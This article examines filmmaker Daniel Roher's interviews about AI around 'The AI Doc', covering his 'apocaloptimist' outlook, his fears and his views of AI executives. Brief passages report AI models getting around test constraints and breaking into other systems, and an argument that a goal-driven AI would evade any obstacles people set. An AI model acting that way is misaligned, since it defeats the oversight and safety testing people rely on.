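# Daniel Roher on AI: Interviews and Public Remarks Around The AI Doc

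## Daniel Roher, the film and the word "apocaloptimist"

Daniel Roher is a Canadian film director who grew up in Toronto and lives in California. *Navalny* (2022), his film about the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, won the Academy Award for best documentary feature. He had earlier made *Once Were Brothers*, about the musician Robbie Robertson and the Band, which opened the Toronto International Film Festival in 2019. In 2025 he directed his first fiction feature, the thriller *Tuner*. In January 2026 he and Charlie Tyrell, also from Toronto, premiered *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a 104-minute documentary about artificial intelligence. Roher spent much of that spring discussing his views on AI in interviews.

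Roher doesn't claim to be an expert. "I didn't understand what AI was," he said in Engadget's *The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI*. He made the film because AI scared him. On screen, he asks beginner's questions of people who build AI, study it, invest in it or object to it.

### Making the film

Accounts of how the project began differ a little. In *Could AI Make This Documentary*, an article for the website Inverse, Bui traces the idea to when Roher learned that he and his wife, the filmmaker Caroline Lindy, were expecting their first child. Roher told Oprah Winfrey, in The Oprah Podcast's *Oprah & Tech Leaders on What AI Means for Your Job*, that his alarm about AI and the news of the pregnancy came "at the exact same time". He told TheWrap that using the baby to frame the story was "an ADHD impulse" he blurted out on a Zoom call. These accounts fit together well enough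 if an AI film was already under discussion and the pregnancy gave it a plot.

Bui reports that the directors planned on one year and took about three. The actual time may have been slightly shorter. In *How The AI Doc Brings a Human Touch to an Existential Crisis*, an interview in the Canadian documentary magazine POV, Tyrell was asked where AI stood when they started work and described the image generators of September 2023, which would put the start roughly two and a half years before the cinema release. Tyrell said that in that time the technology went from nightmarish pictures with six-fingered hands to convincing ones. A documentary about something that changes this fast can be out of date by the time it comes out, and Tyrell told Bui that the hard part was finding "the evergreen version of the story".

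Interviews make up most of the film. Three chief executives took part: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined. Roher says in Toronto Life's *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human* that Elon Musk agreed and then vanished at the last minute. The researchers include Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that AI will probably kill everyone, Peter Diamandis expects abundance, and Timnit Gebru, Emily M. Bender and Karen Hao criticize the industry. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, also have large parts.

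Valerie Veatch, whose AI documentary *Ghost in the Machine* was also at Sundance in 2026, kept the executives out of her film. Bui quotes her as saying of the "tech bros", "I wouldn't trust a story that featured their voices". She worries that films featuring these men end up with the message that the audience should let them carry on building. Roher's answer to Bui, that the more films there are the merrier, was friendly but didn't really engage with this worry.

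The film is also less of a one-man work than its title suggests. Roher told TheWrap that it was made by "a collective of filmmakers", with up to twelve people at a time acting as directors, producers and editors. The producers were Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang, who made *Everything Everywhere All at Once*; Shane Boris and Diane Becker, who produced *Navalny*; and Ted Tremper. Tyrell shaped the material off camera. He told POV that the team made the animation by hand, leaving fingerprints visible on a puppet, partly as a retort to AI. Because so many people shaped the film, a line in it is poor evidence of Roher's own beliefs unless he repeats it elsewhere.

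*The AI Doc* premiered at Sundance on 27 January 2026 and screened at the South by Southwest festival (SXSW) in Austin in March. Focus Features opened it in US cinemas on 27 March, and it later went to the streaming service Peacock. The latest box-office figure, $1.3 million, seems to date from the end of March, a few days after the opening, so the final total may be higher. Critics mostly liked the film, with Rotten Tomatoes rating 86% of 57 reviews positive.

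### Some terms

In his interviews, Roher often uses terms from the film's debates. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces text, images, sound or video on request. Superintelligence means an AI system more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. "Doomer" is an informal term for someone who expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe. The AI race is the competition among companies and countries to build the most powerful AI first. Collective action is many people acting together to get what none of them could get alone, and Roher calls it his main lesson from making the film.

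Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is harder to define. In Creative Collaboration's *'The AI Doc' director* (2026), a repost of a phone interview by the technology site Mashable, the interviewer defined AGI as AI that could replace the average worker. Roher replied that there was "no debate" that AGI already exists by that definition. His own, stricter definition was a system that beats an individual person across a wide variety of tasks, not only at coding or writing essays. He then complained, reasonably, that people can't have a focused discussion without agreeing on what they are discussing.

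### The interviews, and how far to trust them

Roher's main public conversations about AI in 2026, in date order:

- January, Sundance: an interview of Roher and Tyrell by Sharon Waxman, written up as an article by TheWrap, and a filmed panel, Sundance Institute's *Beyond the Hype*, with Tyrell, Kwan and Veatch.
- March, before the release: a Zoom interview with both directors, printed as questions and answers in POV, and the Inverse article by Bui.
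- 24 March: The Oprah Podcast, on video, with Roher joining from Europe, and a studio interview, VICE's *Should You Fear An AI Apocalypse w/ Oscar Winner Daniel Roher* (2026).
- 26 March: a film podcast, Next Best Picture's *Interview With "The AI Doc" Co-Director Daniel Roher* (2026).
- 31 March: a 24-minute episode of The Engadget Podcast, the source of Engadget's article.
- April: the Toronto Life interview, a page of questions and answers that ran in print as *Model Citizen* (2026).
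- By 10 April: the Mashable phone interview.
- 21 April: a radio conversation with Scott Tong of *Here & Now*, WBUR's *'AI Doc' explores promises and risks of rapidly developing artificial intelligence* (2026).
- 8 October: the news programme *Democracy Now!*
- 14 October: the public radio show *RadioWest*.

Most of this material is publicity from around the release date, and Roher reuses some of his lines. He told both Toronto Life and Mashable the same joke about Altman arriving in the world in a turtleneck, ready for a speech at Davos. This repetition helps when checking quotations, since two editors are unlikely to have invented the same line, but it also means the interviews are not independent evidence of what he thinks.

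Most of the printed versions are edited. Toronto Life and POV say they edited for length and clarity, and Mashable says it lightly edited some quotes. Engadget's article mixes Roher's words with the writer's paraphrase, which can go further than he does. Engadget writes that Roher believes people can shape the future by criticising AI "or outright rejecting it", but he told Mashable that AI isn't going anywhere and that, though he understands the impulse to refuse it altogether, doing so is probably not healthy in the long run.

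The Oprah text needs the most care. It is a machine transcript that renders Roher as "Daniel Roar", Demis Hassabis as "Dmitri Sassabis" and, at one point, "apocaloptimist" as "apocalyptic optimist". It doesn't label the speakers or separate film clips from the studio talk, so a reader could easily credit Roher with someone else's words. The line about civilisation being five missed meals from anarchy, for example, comes from Winfrey's conversation with Harris and Raskin. Anyone quoting Roher from this transcript should check the wording against the audio.

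TheWrap's article mistakenly places the interview at the 2025 Sundance festival, a year before the film premiered there. It also quotes Roher as saying "Daniel was on the ground interviewing the subjects" and adding that he couldn't do that himself. The remark is almost certainly Tyrell's, since Roher is unlikely to talk about himself in the third person. Bui's article wrongly treats generative AI as another name for AI that surpasses humans, which Roher didn't say.

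So the safest evidence is whatever Roher says in similar words to several outlets. His definition of "apocaloptimist" passes that test fairly well.

### What Roher means by "apocaloptimist"

Roher explains the word most fully in Toronto Life. He says people frame AI as a technology that will either end the world or save it, and an apocaloptimist "refuses the binary". He calls this "the discipline of acknowledging awe and anxiety simultaneously". As examples, he says he finds it empowering to use Anthropic's chatbot Claude for research, while other AI products strike him as destabilising and ethically murky. He also says companies release those products faster than society can absorb them.

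He called it "a worldview" to Engadget and again rejected a binary, adding that unvarnished optimism is "sort of a fallacy". He used "worldview" again with Winfrey and said that promise and peril are "threaded together", but he went further than in the other two definitions. In the same answer he discussed common-sense policies that could steer AI towards a future people want, and a few minutes later he said that being an apocaloptimist includes "refusing to be cynical" and believing in collective action.

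Roher uses "apocaloptimist" to describe AI as both promising and dangerous, and to commit the speaker to doing something about it. In Toronto Life, the commitment comes up only in the next answer, when the interviewer asks whether humanity is doomed and Roher insists that people have agency. In Engadget, it appears in a separate remark, "Collective action matters." But he clearly considers it part of the word's meaning. He told Bui that he spends money with companies closer to his values and votes for politicians who take AI seriously, and called these ways to "live and embody the apocaloptimist mantra".

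Seeing AI as both wonderful and dangerous doesn't by itself commit anyone to act. A person could hold that view and still conclude that a handful of companies will settle the matter whatever the public does. Meanwhile, many doomers campaign hard even though they expect the worst. To justify acting, Roher needs a further belief, that the outcome is still open and ordinary people can change it. He does hold that belief, but he expresses it mostly in terms of will, calling apocaloptimism a "discipline", a choice and a refusal. Those words describe adopting an attitude and are somewhat weak as reasons to think the attitude is correct.

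"Refusing the binary" is also easier for some questions than for others. AI can help a filmmaker with research and also flood the internet with fakes, so "both" is an accurate description of its effects. But "both" can't be the answer on existential risk, because humanity either survives or it doesn't. Somebody who is unsure which will happen needs to say how likely each outcome is.

Roher attaches no probability or date to apocaloptimism, and he doesn't offer it as a forecast. He told Winfrey to take confident predictions with a grain of salt, whether they promise the greatest thing since sliced bread or the end of the world in five years. He doesn't always avoid predictions himself. Talking to Engadget about people who say everyone is finished, he answered "no fuck you, we're not". Taken literally, that is a prediction, though it reads better as a refusal to give up.

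Tyrell also uses the word, but with a different emphasis. "I believe in the technology, but I don't believe in the tech companies," he told Bui, before calling himself fully an apocaloptimist. Roher, by contrast, attributes both the good and the bad to the technology itself in his three definitions.

### The word before the film

The word "apocaloptimist" predates the documentary, although Bui writes that the film coined it. Farmer (2025), in *Spiritual Snacks for the Soul*, devoted a short podcast episode to being an "apocaloptimist" on 17 February 2025, almost a year before the premiere and about ten months before the announcement of the film's title. New Philosopher's *Apocaloptimism*, an essay about climate change, is probably older. It is undated, but it opens with a quotation about "the decade that just ended", which suggests it was written around 2020. The essay describes the word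 as borrowed, so someone had used it even earlier.

Other sources use looser variants of the word. Buddhist Geeks' *Apocoloptimism*, an undated page that spells the word slightly differently, says that a friend passed it on "several years ago". The sociologist Dana Fisher gave a TED talk in October 2024 on being an "apocalyptic optimist" about the climate, according to American University's *CECE Director Dana R. Fisher Gives a TED Talk*. It's unclear whether Roher's team picked the term up somewhere or arrived at it independently, since several people could have made the same pun.

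Roher did change the word's meaning. He keeps the optimism but drops the prediction of a happy ending found in the older uses. Farmer's apocaloptimist thinks that things may be falling apart and "still believes that in the end, everything will turn out okay". In the definition that New Philosopher borrows, an apocaloptimist is sure that "it's all going to shit" but expects a good ending anyway.

The New Philosopher essay also makes the word less about prediction, in its own way. Its apocaloptimist helps clean up a polluted canal because the canal needs cleaning, without first asking whether this makes any difference to the planet, so she can act without hope. Roher's apocaloptimist needs some hope, because he asks people to act on the grounds that millions of small efforts add up to a force strong enough to push back against the companies. If they don't add up, his case for acting is in doubt,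 but the essay's still holds.

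## What Roher fears, and how making the film changed that

Roher says he started out with very little of that hope. He told Engadget that he was "scared shitless" and couldn't see why people talked about AI as if it were either the apocalypse or the greatest thing ever. On The Oprah Podcast, he said he watched AI take over the headlines and began to grasp how much it might change. His wife's pregnancy brought him both joy and "profound anxiety and dread".

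Roher was also reluctant to make the film. Silverstein (2026), in *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, an account of the premiere published on Sundance's website, reports that when the producers asked Roher to join the project, his first answer was "absolutely fucking not". He had just made *Navalny*. They told him the subject was too important to refuse, and even after starting work he thought he had made "a grave mistake". In other interviews he gives a simpler account, in which he made the film to understand AI because it frightened him. Both accounts can be true, but fear alone did not get him to make the film.

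Some of the footage shows his confusion at the time. In a clip that Winfrey played, he interrupts an explanation of superintelligence to say that it sounds like "sci-fi bullshit" to him and that he is just trying to understand. Such clips are useful because the other evidence of his early views comes from memory. He gave all these interviews in 2026, after finishing a film about how he changed, and a person in that position might remember changing more than he did.

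Silverstein reports that the team pre-interviewed about 140 people and that Roher then interviewed more than 40. Their views pulled him in opposite directions. One person in the film warns of "the last mistake humans will ever get to make", while another calls this "the best possible time in human history to have a child". In IndieWire's *'The AI Doc' Director Daniel Roher Gets Real About Generative AI*, he agreed with the interviewer that the film swings back and forth and said this "intellectual oscillation" was true to his own experience. In the April Mashable interview that Creative Collaboration reposted, he said he couldn't dismiss one side as cranks because the people telling him opposite things were all intelligent and well read.

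Roher says he lost his cynicism while making the film. He told Winfrey that at the beginning he would have asked what people so small could do against such "gargantuan power", but by the end he believed in collective action. He similarly told Mashable that five years earlier he would have said that AI was going to be terrible and "there's nothing we can do in the face of this".

The two accounts agree, though he also described the change to Winfrey as "sort of the arc of my character", which may partly reflect a narrated documentary's need for an arc. He told Mashable that fatherhood was the reason, saying that "it's irresponsible to be a parent and to be nihilistic or cynical". That describes a parent's duties but leaves open whether the public has any influence over AI. Nonfics' *The AI Doc*, a mostly friendly review, ends with its writer still cynical, arguing that most people enjoy AI's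 "dazzling distractions" too much to act.

### October 2026, and what actually changed

Roher was still talking about fear six months after the film opened. "I'm really scared," he says in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), the published summary of his appearance on 8 October. He said he was struggling to "compartmentalize what I learned, what I know, what I understand" and what he saw happening around him. Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026) reports that by August AI companies had publicly stated that their models had got around test constraints and broken into other systems. The October summary connects Roher's fear to AI-driven hacks by mentioning them just before it quotes him, but his quoted words don't refer to any particular event.

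The following week, RadioWest introduced a conversation with Roher and Tyrell by saying that what Roher learned had made him feel better "and also worse". The phrase is the station's, but it fits what Roher had been saying since the spring.

Roher's October remark doesn't show that he now thinks AI is more dangerous than he did when the film came out. In March he had already told Winfrey "this is really scary", and in April he told Mashable "this is fucking terrifying", which is stronger than anything in the Democracy Now! summary. If he is more frightened now, it might be because he thinks catastrophe has become likelier, but it might also be because AI is in the news every day, or because his son, who was not yet born in the film, is now a small boy running around his house.

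There is better evidence from April that his judgement of the danger shifted. Mashable asked how his thinking had evolved since the film wrapped, and he answered, "I'm just becoming more and more concerned." He cited the use of AI in armed conflicts and the way some companies ignored limits that others had set. He seems to have become more worried about war and about how companies behave. He didn't mention existential risk in that answer, so it would be a stretch to infer a view about extinction from it.

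Roher originally didn't know what AI was, but by April he could ask an interviewer to define AGI before discussing it and then offer a stricter definition himself. He doesn't claim to have mastered the subject. When POV asked whether AI or a baby was harder to understand, he picked AI, calling it "esoteric and spiritual and technical and intimidating".

The best-supported change is in Roher's sense of power. He described how he felt before and after to two outlets in similar terms, and the change is large. Making the film seems to have left him at least as frightened as he was at the start, somewhat better informed and much less resigned. This differs a bit from the film's subtitle, where "became an apocaloptimist" suggests that he cheered up.

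### Existential risk

On existential risk, Roher mostly offers advice about whom to believe. Turner's short notice for Air Mail, *The AI Doc*, quotes him telling IndieWire, "Don't listen to people who make bold proclamations," a blunter version of his warning to Winfrey about confident predictions. Roher added that people don't know what the future is, and that "we have agency over our own lives and how we use this technology".

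Roher doesn't appear to have given a probability of catastrophe, or a date for one, in any interview. Some people who work on AI risk think that "their kids won't see high school", according to a RogerEbert.com review of the film, *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, but Roher hasn't adopted that forecast. He also doesn't explain in these interviews how AI could kill everyone. Harris and Raskin did so on Winfrey's show, after he had left the call. They argued that a system built to reach its goals despite obstacles would get around any that people set up, and might treat humanity as road builders treat an ant colony.

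Roher's advice is sound as a warning against certainty. When people who have studied a question for years disagree this badly, many of them must be wrong, and an outsider has no good reason to be sure which. But this uncertainty doesn't mean the risk is small.

Suppose, for illustration, that half the experts put the chance of extinction at 80% and the other half put it at 2%. Someone who trusts both groups equally should estimate about 41%. Even someone who gives the optimists nine times as much weight should estimate nearly 10%. If one credible group is very worried, someone unsure which group is right will tend to have a fairly high estimate.

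Roher's rule also doesn't apply to many of the people who worry about extinction, because they aren't certain it will happen. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten hasn't made a bold proclamation, and one in ten would still be an emergency. Roher's example of a claim to distrust, that the world will end in five years, combines an outcome with a deadline, and a person can reasonably reject the deadline while still worrying about the outcome.

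The truth needn't lie midway between the camps either. The doomers or the optimists could simply be right. Both could also be wrong, since they all assume that AI will become enormously powerful and argue only about whether this will be good. According to Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026), a panel of academics who discussed the film after a screening agreed that it brought in diverse voices but amplified hype. That complaint gets harder to defend as AI keeps improving, and Roher told Mashable that what he had observed didn't look like a plateau. Still, the panel could be right, and averaging the two camps' views wouldn't lead anyone to its position.

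Checking the claims one at a time is more useful. TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review*, which calls the film an "unproductive both-sides documentary", does this with the promise of a "post-scarcity" society where nobody has to work. It points out that health insurers will still want payment from the people who lost their jobs to AI. The objection may have an answer, but a viewer can evaluate it. Roher's advice to distrust confident people gives a viewer much less to evaluate. His point about agency doesn't solve this, because people can decide how they use a chatbot without affecting whether a laboratory builds something that could kill them.

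### Jobs, weapons and the film business

Roher is far more specific about nearer harms. He told POV that when the team started, experts said to "look out for the next two years" and predicted that people would begin losing their jobs and that autonomous warfare and surveillance would become hot-button political issues. By March 2026, he said, these "what ifs" were dominating the headlines "almost like clockwork", and it had been uncomfortable to watch.

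This is only modest evidence in the experts' favour. Roher recalled the warnings that came true without listing the ones that didn't. With more than 40 people on camera and about 140 in the pre-interviews, someone was likely to be right about most things. The experts were also partly predicting public attention. Politicians and journalists can argue about AI and unemployment well before AI has raised unemployment by much, so headlines are weak evidence that the harm arrived when predicted.

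The remark seems at odds with his advice to ignore bold proclamations. These people made fairly bold predictions about a two-year period, and he thinks they were right. If they were, their record is a reason to listen to them more than to experts who did worse, at least about the next few years. It is less of a reason to listen to them about extinction, which nobody has a record of predicting.

Roher makes his own predictions about work. When Mashable asked him about AI that could replace the average worker, he said that AI can already write an article, conduct an interview, write a movie and drive a truck, and that the world's bureaucracies are just slow to adopt it. The interviewer objected that it still needs "quite a bit of babysitting". On Roher's view, slow institutions protect many jobs, and that protection would probably not last.

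His predictions about his own trade are bleaker than the rest. He told POV that "there will be fewer writers," cinematographers and directors, and that fewer things will get made. He didn't know how much longer people would make movies "in a traditional sense", and he felt lucky to be making at least one more. He didn't qualify these predictions. He knows the film business far better than he knows AI, which may explain his confidence, but his rule about people who claim to know the future should apply here too.

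One part of the forecast is questionable. Cheaper tools usually lead people to make more of something, and in the same interview Tyrell said that if audiences want stories that AI can produce faster and more cheaply, someone will make them. There could easily be more films and fewer jobs in film. Roher's main worry would still stand, because he seems to care most about the people and hardly mentions money. He said many of them "won't get to live their dreams in a traditional sense". He told Mashable about creative friends who tried ChatGPT or OpenAI's video generator Sora and felt that the thing they had trained for all their lives "no longer has any value". In Toronto Life he hoped that his son's life would not be "defined by a crisis of purpose".

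Roher counters this with his belief that his "lived experience" puts him in a different category from a machine trained on "regurgitated knowledge". He asks whether a tool empowers him or replaces him, and admits that the same tool can do both. He also admits that his preference for "the artist's hand" may be naive. But a film can express a unique life and still lose its funding to a cheaper one that audiences like well enough, so his hope depends on viewers refusing to watch the cheaper one. He says that he would refuse, and that everyone else will have to as well.

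### "The world's always ending"

Roher's most personal answer to these fears comes from his family. He told Toronto Life that in the film he breaks down in front of his parents at the thought of bringing a son into a world on the edge of disaster. They remind him that some threat of apocalypse has always existed. The Nazis deported his grandfather to Auschwitz at 14, and he was the only one of his family to survive. He started again in Canada, where he fell in love and had children. In a later voice-over, Roher's wife, Lindy, says, "The world's always ending, but the world's always beginning too." Roher said, "I choose to believe that."

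This history is very weak evidence about AI. Anyone able to look back will find that humanity survived every earlier threat, however likely extinction was. Those threats also had different causes, so surviving one is little evidence that we will survive the next. The RogerEbert.com review calls it "comforting" to treat AI warnings like the doomsaying of the nuclear age, then says there is more to worry about than most people know. The grandfather's story isn't reassuring about the odds either, because the catastrophe did happen to nearly everyone in his family. He could rebuild because he lived and could go to Canada, but extinction would leave no survivors and no refuge.

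The story works much better as a reason to have children and keep working. Earlier generations raised families without knowing whether the worst would happen, and many of those lives were well worth living. A couple can accept that reasoning and still believe the danger is serious. "I choose to believe that" makes more sense as a decision about how to live than as a judgment about probability.

Other people in the film face the same uncertainty and decide differently. In a clip transcribed in KVCR's *Expert talks about the Pentagon's use of artificial intelligence* (2026), Roher asks Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whether he wants children. Hendrycks would rather "get through this critical period" first. Yudkowsky says he would want them "in some other world than this world". According to Silverstein, Altman says he isn't scared and is expecting a child in March. These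 plans are a poor basis for inferring the odds, since Roher became a father while terrified.

Roher doesn't act as though history guarantees a good outcome. He told TheWrap that having a child is "the most life-affirming, joyful, optimistic action one can take", and that all the work on the film was meant to ensure that children have a "recognizable" future. He would have had much less reason to make the film if he thought the world would carry on regardless, as it always has.

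## What Roher says about AI companies and their leaders

Roher worries about the future in large part because of the people who run AI companies. He interviewed three of the most powerful for the film and came away with a clearly good opinion of only one.

### Getting the interviews

Roher told Toronto Life that most of the chief executives said no at first. He credits the producer Ted Tremper, who had worked on the *Borat* sequel and "just kept circling back". Roher described the method to TheWrap as a "full-court press", in which the team tried several routes at once and looked for anyone who knew an executive's chief of staff or babysitter.

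Liedtke reports in *Sam Altman turned down a documentary’s requests to talk* (2026) that another director, Adam Bhala Lough, spent months emailing and phoning Sam Altman for a documentary without getting an interview. Lough eventually commissioned a chatbot imitation of Altman and made it the main character of *Deepfaking Sam Altman*.

Accounts of Musk's absence differ. Silverstein writes that Musk and Zuckerberg both declined. Roher says Musk agreed and then vanished. The producers Diane Becker and Tremper said the same on The Business, a public radio show about the film industry, according to the description of the episode *A human conversation with the producers of ‘The AI Doc’* (2026). All three worked on the film, so this is the filmmakers' version.

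Roher is fairly mild about Musk and Zuckerberg. When POV asked what he would have asked them, he said the same questions he asked the other executives. He added that Zuckerberg had been at the forefront of social media, whose unintended uses were "pretty devastating", and that he would be curious how the two men now think about this. Tyrell was more pointed, complaining that Musk's chatbot Grok is all over X and that nobody gets to vote on the AI features companies add to their products. Zuckerberg's absence is a loss because viewers could have compared what he once promised about social media with what happened.

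### Altman, Amodei and Hassabis

Toronto Life's interviewer said many people see these executives as monsters and asked which was the scariest. Roher picked Altman, calling him "extraordinarily good at acting human" and "a genius communicator" who can dominate a room. He acknowledged that performing is more or less Altman's job, but he found Altman's views on how companies release AI "insufficient". Liedtke also noticed Altman's manner, describing his "deliberate, almost soothing way of talking".

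Roher said Amodei talks about the AI industry as if it were a high school full of kids he likes and doesn't like. Roher found this terrifying in someone helping to "hurl humanity toward an uncertain future", and compared the chief executives to mean girls gossiping in the cafeteria. Continuing the joke, the interviewer asked him to choose between Amodei and Hassabis. Roher chose Hassabis, calling him "thoughtful, humble and curious" and a family man. He said Amodei seemed less grounded and more a part of "the billionaire tech bubble", perhaps because Amodei has no children. "I'm being unfair," Roher said, but he still found it harder to picture Amodei as a long-term steward.

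Roher was being unfair, and his own opinion of Altman contradicts the test. Altman became a parent in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity* (2026), but Roher still thinks he is the scariest of the three. Fatherhood changed Roher a great deal, and he may be assuming that it does the same for everyone.

The praise for Hassabis is not much better founded. Roher says Altman can perform convincingly in an interview. If so, another executive might feign modesty, and Roher seems to have taken Hassabis's modesty at face value. He was also answering a magazine's playful question about whom he liked better, so the ranking shouldn't carry much weight.

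His complaint about Altman's answers is different because other people can check it. In the film, Roher asks what steps "the head honchos" will take to focus on safety. *The AI Doc Your Questions Answered* (2026) prints the reply. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international ban on frontier AI development. Altman says a company creates a new model, tests it carefully, releases it gradually, finds out whether it is safe and only then takes the next step. When Roher looks confused, Altman adds that this is less flashy than one brilliant scientist inventing a perfectly controllable system, but he believes it is what will happen.

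For ordinary faults this is a decent plan, because a small release can expose a problem while it affects few people. But it assumes that early failures will be recoverable and that a model's behaviour in tests predicts what it will do later. MIRI rejects the second assumption, arguing that tests in controlled scenarios can't reliably show how an AI would act at a completely different level of capability. MIRI has an obvious interest in making the plan look bad, but it also quotes researchers at OpenAI, Altman's company, who wrote that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence". So "insufficient" seems right about superintelligence but rather harsh about chatbots. Roher didn't draw that distinction or tell Toronto Life what was missing.

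### The charges against the industry

Roher's broadest complaint is that companies put AI systems on the market faster than people can absorb them "psychologically, socially or politically". He gave Engadget the example of OpenAI's video app Sora, which he said the company released "without any thoughtfulness". Altman says that releases are gradual, and both men could be right, because Altman's plan is about whether a model is safe to release. A company could test each model properly, introduce it to a few users at a time, and still bring out new ones much faster than schools or courts can adjust. MIRI notes that ChatGPT scored in the bottom 10% on the bar exam at its launch and in the top 10% four months later.

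The charge that AI's leaders have a narrow view of human life is much weaker. When Engadget's interviewer mentioned Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who had recently boasted of having no inner thoughts, Roher replied, "They're just fucking weird." He called them nerds who got rich by being born at the right time, and said their worldview was "callous and cold and calculated". He generalized from one investor's odd remark to a whole class of people, and if that class includes Hassabis, the criticism is hard to reconcile with what Roher told Toronto Life. Nobody can check whether a billionaire understands "what it is to exist", either. A more modest version of the charge makes sense. Very rich people won't lose their homes if AI takes their jobs, so they may underestimate what losing a job would do to others.

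Roher also told Engadget that the leaders are "just motivated" by the optimism of "the greatest profit-making technology in the history of humanity". According to Liedtke, the combined market value of seven big technology companies has risen by $12 trillion since ChatGPT's release. Roher can only guess whether money drives any particular executive, but he doesn't need to, because someone whose fortune depends on the answer is a poor judge of whether AI is safe, however sincere they are. An unnamed speaker in a clip of company leaders on The Oprah Podcast comes close to admitting this, asking "Can I even say my motivations were always perfectly clear?" and answering "Of course not."

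Companies' actions are better evidence than their leaders' personalities. MIRI points out that OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, which worked on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, about ten months after creating it, and that the team's lead researchers left citing safety concerns. A few examples like that would support Roher's case better than the turtleneck joke does.

His last charge is that the leaders "don't have clarity" and "can't make you feel better". But he also advises distrusting anyone who claims to see the future clearly, so it's difficult to see what a good answer would have been. Making an anxious father feel better isn't really a chief executive's duty, either. A stronger complaint would be that these people admit they don't know how AI will turn out and keep building it anyway.

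### Two moments from the film

Altman makes the clearest such admission, which several accounts treat as a small confession. TechRepublic, for instance, writes that Roher asked whether Altman could reassure him that everything would be fine, and that Altman replied, "That is impossible." In the slightly different clip on Winfrey's show, Roher himself says that it would be impossible to ask Altman to promise that this will go well, and Altman agrees.

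The exchange alone doesn't prove much, since no surgeon can promise that an operation will go well, and patients still sensibly agree to operations. The important questions are how large the risk is and who agreed to take it. MIRI quotes Amodei as putting the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10 and 25 percent. It compares this with NASA's limit for crewed launches, a 1-in-270 chance of killing the crew. Amodei's range is roughly 27 to 68 times higher. The comparison is loose, since NASA's limit covers a single launch and Amodei was speaking about AI as a whole, but the public hasn't volunteered for the risk as astronauts do. If Amodei's estimate is anywhere near right, it is far more alarming than Altman's refusal to promise.

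In the other moment, Amodei tells Roher that "this train isn't going to stop" and that anyone who steps in front of it will "get squished". Liedtke and TechRepublic both attribute the line to Amodei.

The belief that AI is coming whatever anyone does is convenient for someone who helps build it. It makes building AI look much less like a choice, and it lets a company say that the world is better off with a careful builder among the reckless ones. That doesn't make the belief false. MIRI, which has no wish to excuse the companies, also accepts that no single chief executive can end the race, and reports that several say they would pause if their competitors did. But we can learn little about what governments could do together from Amodei's image of one person getting squished on the train tracks. Countries have agreed to ban other dangerous technologies, such as biological weapons.

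Roher accepts about half of this. He doesn't expect anyone to stop AI entirely, but he thinks the public can still influence where it goes, so he disagrees with Amodei about steering. His position is closer to the executives' than his language suggests, and far from that of MIRI, which thinks that nobody currently knows how to steer a superintelligence and that building one would therefore kill everyone.

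### The tools and the people who sell them

Roher dislikes the industry but praises one of its products by name, Claude, which is made by Amodei's company. But he told POV that, apart from research for his writing, AI hasn't entered his daily life in any meaningful way.

Finding a product useful is consistent with finding its maker's chief executive a bit ungrounded. But the product's usefulness to a filmmaker isn't evidence about Anthropic's safety practices, and Roher doesn't claim it is.

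He also distinguishes between companies, and told Bui that he spends his money with those closer to his values. He didn't name them, and his use of Claude doesn't show which ones he meant. If the race itself is the problem, spending this way still contributes to it, because the money helps even the most careful company build its next model. But when customers choose more careful companies, the others have some reason to be more careful too.

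Tyrell told Bui that he believes in the technology but not in the tech companies. His position is simpler than Roher's and in one way harsher, because it makes no exception for the better companies that Roher says he pays. Tyrell is also more trusting of AI itself. His remark suggests that the same technology would be fine in other hands, while Roher blames some of the harm on the technology. MIRI would tell both of them that ownership is irrelevant, because it expects government laboratories to do no better with superintelligence than companies would.

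### Is the film too even-handed?

Some critics find the film softer on the executives than Roher is in interviews. TheWrap's reviewer complains that it lets each side speak at length "unchallenged" and lends "equal credence" to both. When Roher asks whether people should have a child now, the critics of AI say no, and the chief executives, who have "an extreme financial stake" in AI's adoption, say yes. According to the review, the film never really engages with this conflict of interest and ends on the generic lesson that both sides have problems and everyone must do their best.

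The reviewer's point about the conflict of interest stands, but "unchallenged" overstates it a little. Roher asked Altman for concrete steps, and when he seemed confused by the first answer, Altman gave a second. Silverstein, writing for the festival that premiered the film, says that it "never pretends neutrality is the goal" and lists the harms it covers, including suicides, deepfake abuse and environmental damage from data centres. Still, Roher challenged Altman only gently, and listing AI's harms doesn't tell viewers who profits from playing them down.

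In an interview with Filmmaker just before Sundance, *We Will Be Passing Out Little NOT AI Buttons to Our Audiences*, Veatch objected to having the executives on screen at all and summed up the message of such films as "let the boys keep building their toys". She didn't name *The AI Doc*, but Bui later juxtaposed the remark with it. Veatch told the magazine Documentary that meeting the big streaming services' style guidelines costs at least $1 million, and that the films on this subject that get funding are the ones that let the industry carry on. She paid for most of *Ghost in the Machine* herself.

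This is only partly fair as a description of Roher's film. According to TechRepublic, the film ends by arguing for international coordination, corporate transparency, legal accountability and regulation that adapts as the technology changes, which is much more than leaving the boys to their toys. But it doesn't call for a halt, so AI development would continue under stricter rules, and Veatch might well say that this proves her point.

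Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* criticizes the film from the opposite direction, accusing it of making the loudest doomers look reasonable by "sanding off their wild opinions". The film could have been too gentle with everybody, so criticism from both sides doesn't show that it got the balance right.

Roher has two replies, though he didn't give either in direct answer to these critics. He told Engadget that the film is a sort of "first date" with AI, where people hear from the boosters and the critics. Bui reports that Roher and Tyrell made it for "the non-techy people out there, the moms and dads of the world". This supports including the executives, because newcomers should see who is building AI, and "That is impossible" has more force coming from Altman than from one of his opponents. But it's a poor reason to go easy on them. People who already follow the industry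 can discount what a chief executive says about his own product. Newcomers most need the film to point out the conflict of interest, so the "first date" defence strengthens TheWrap's objection.

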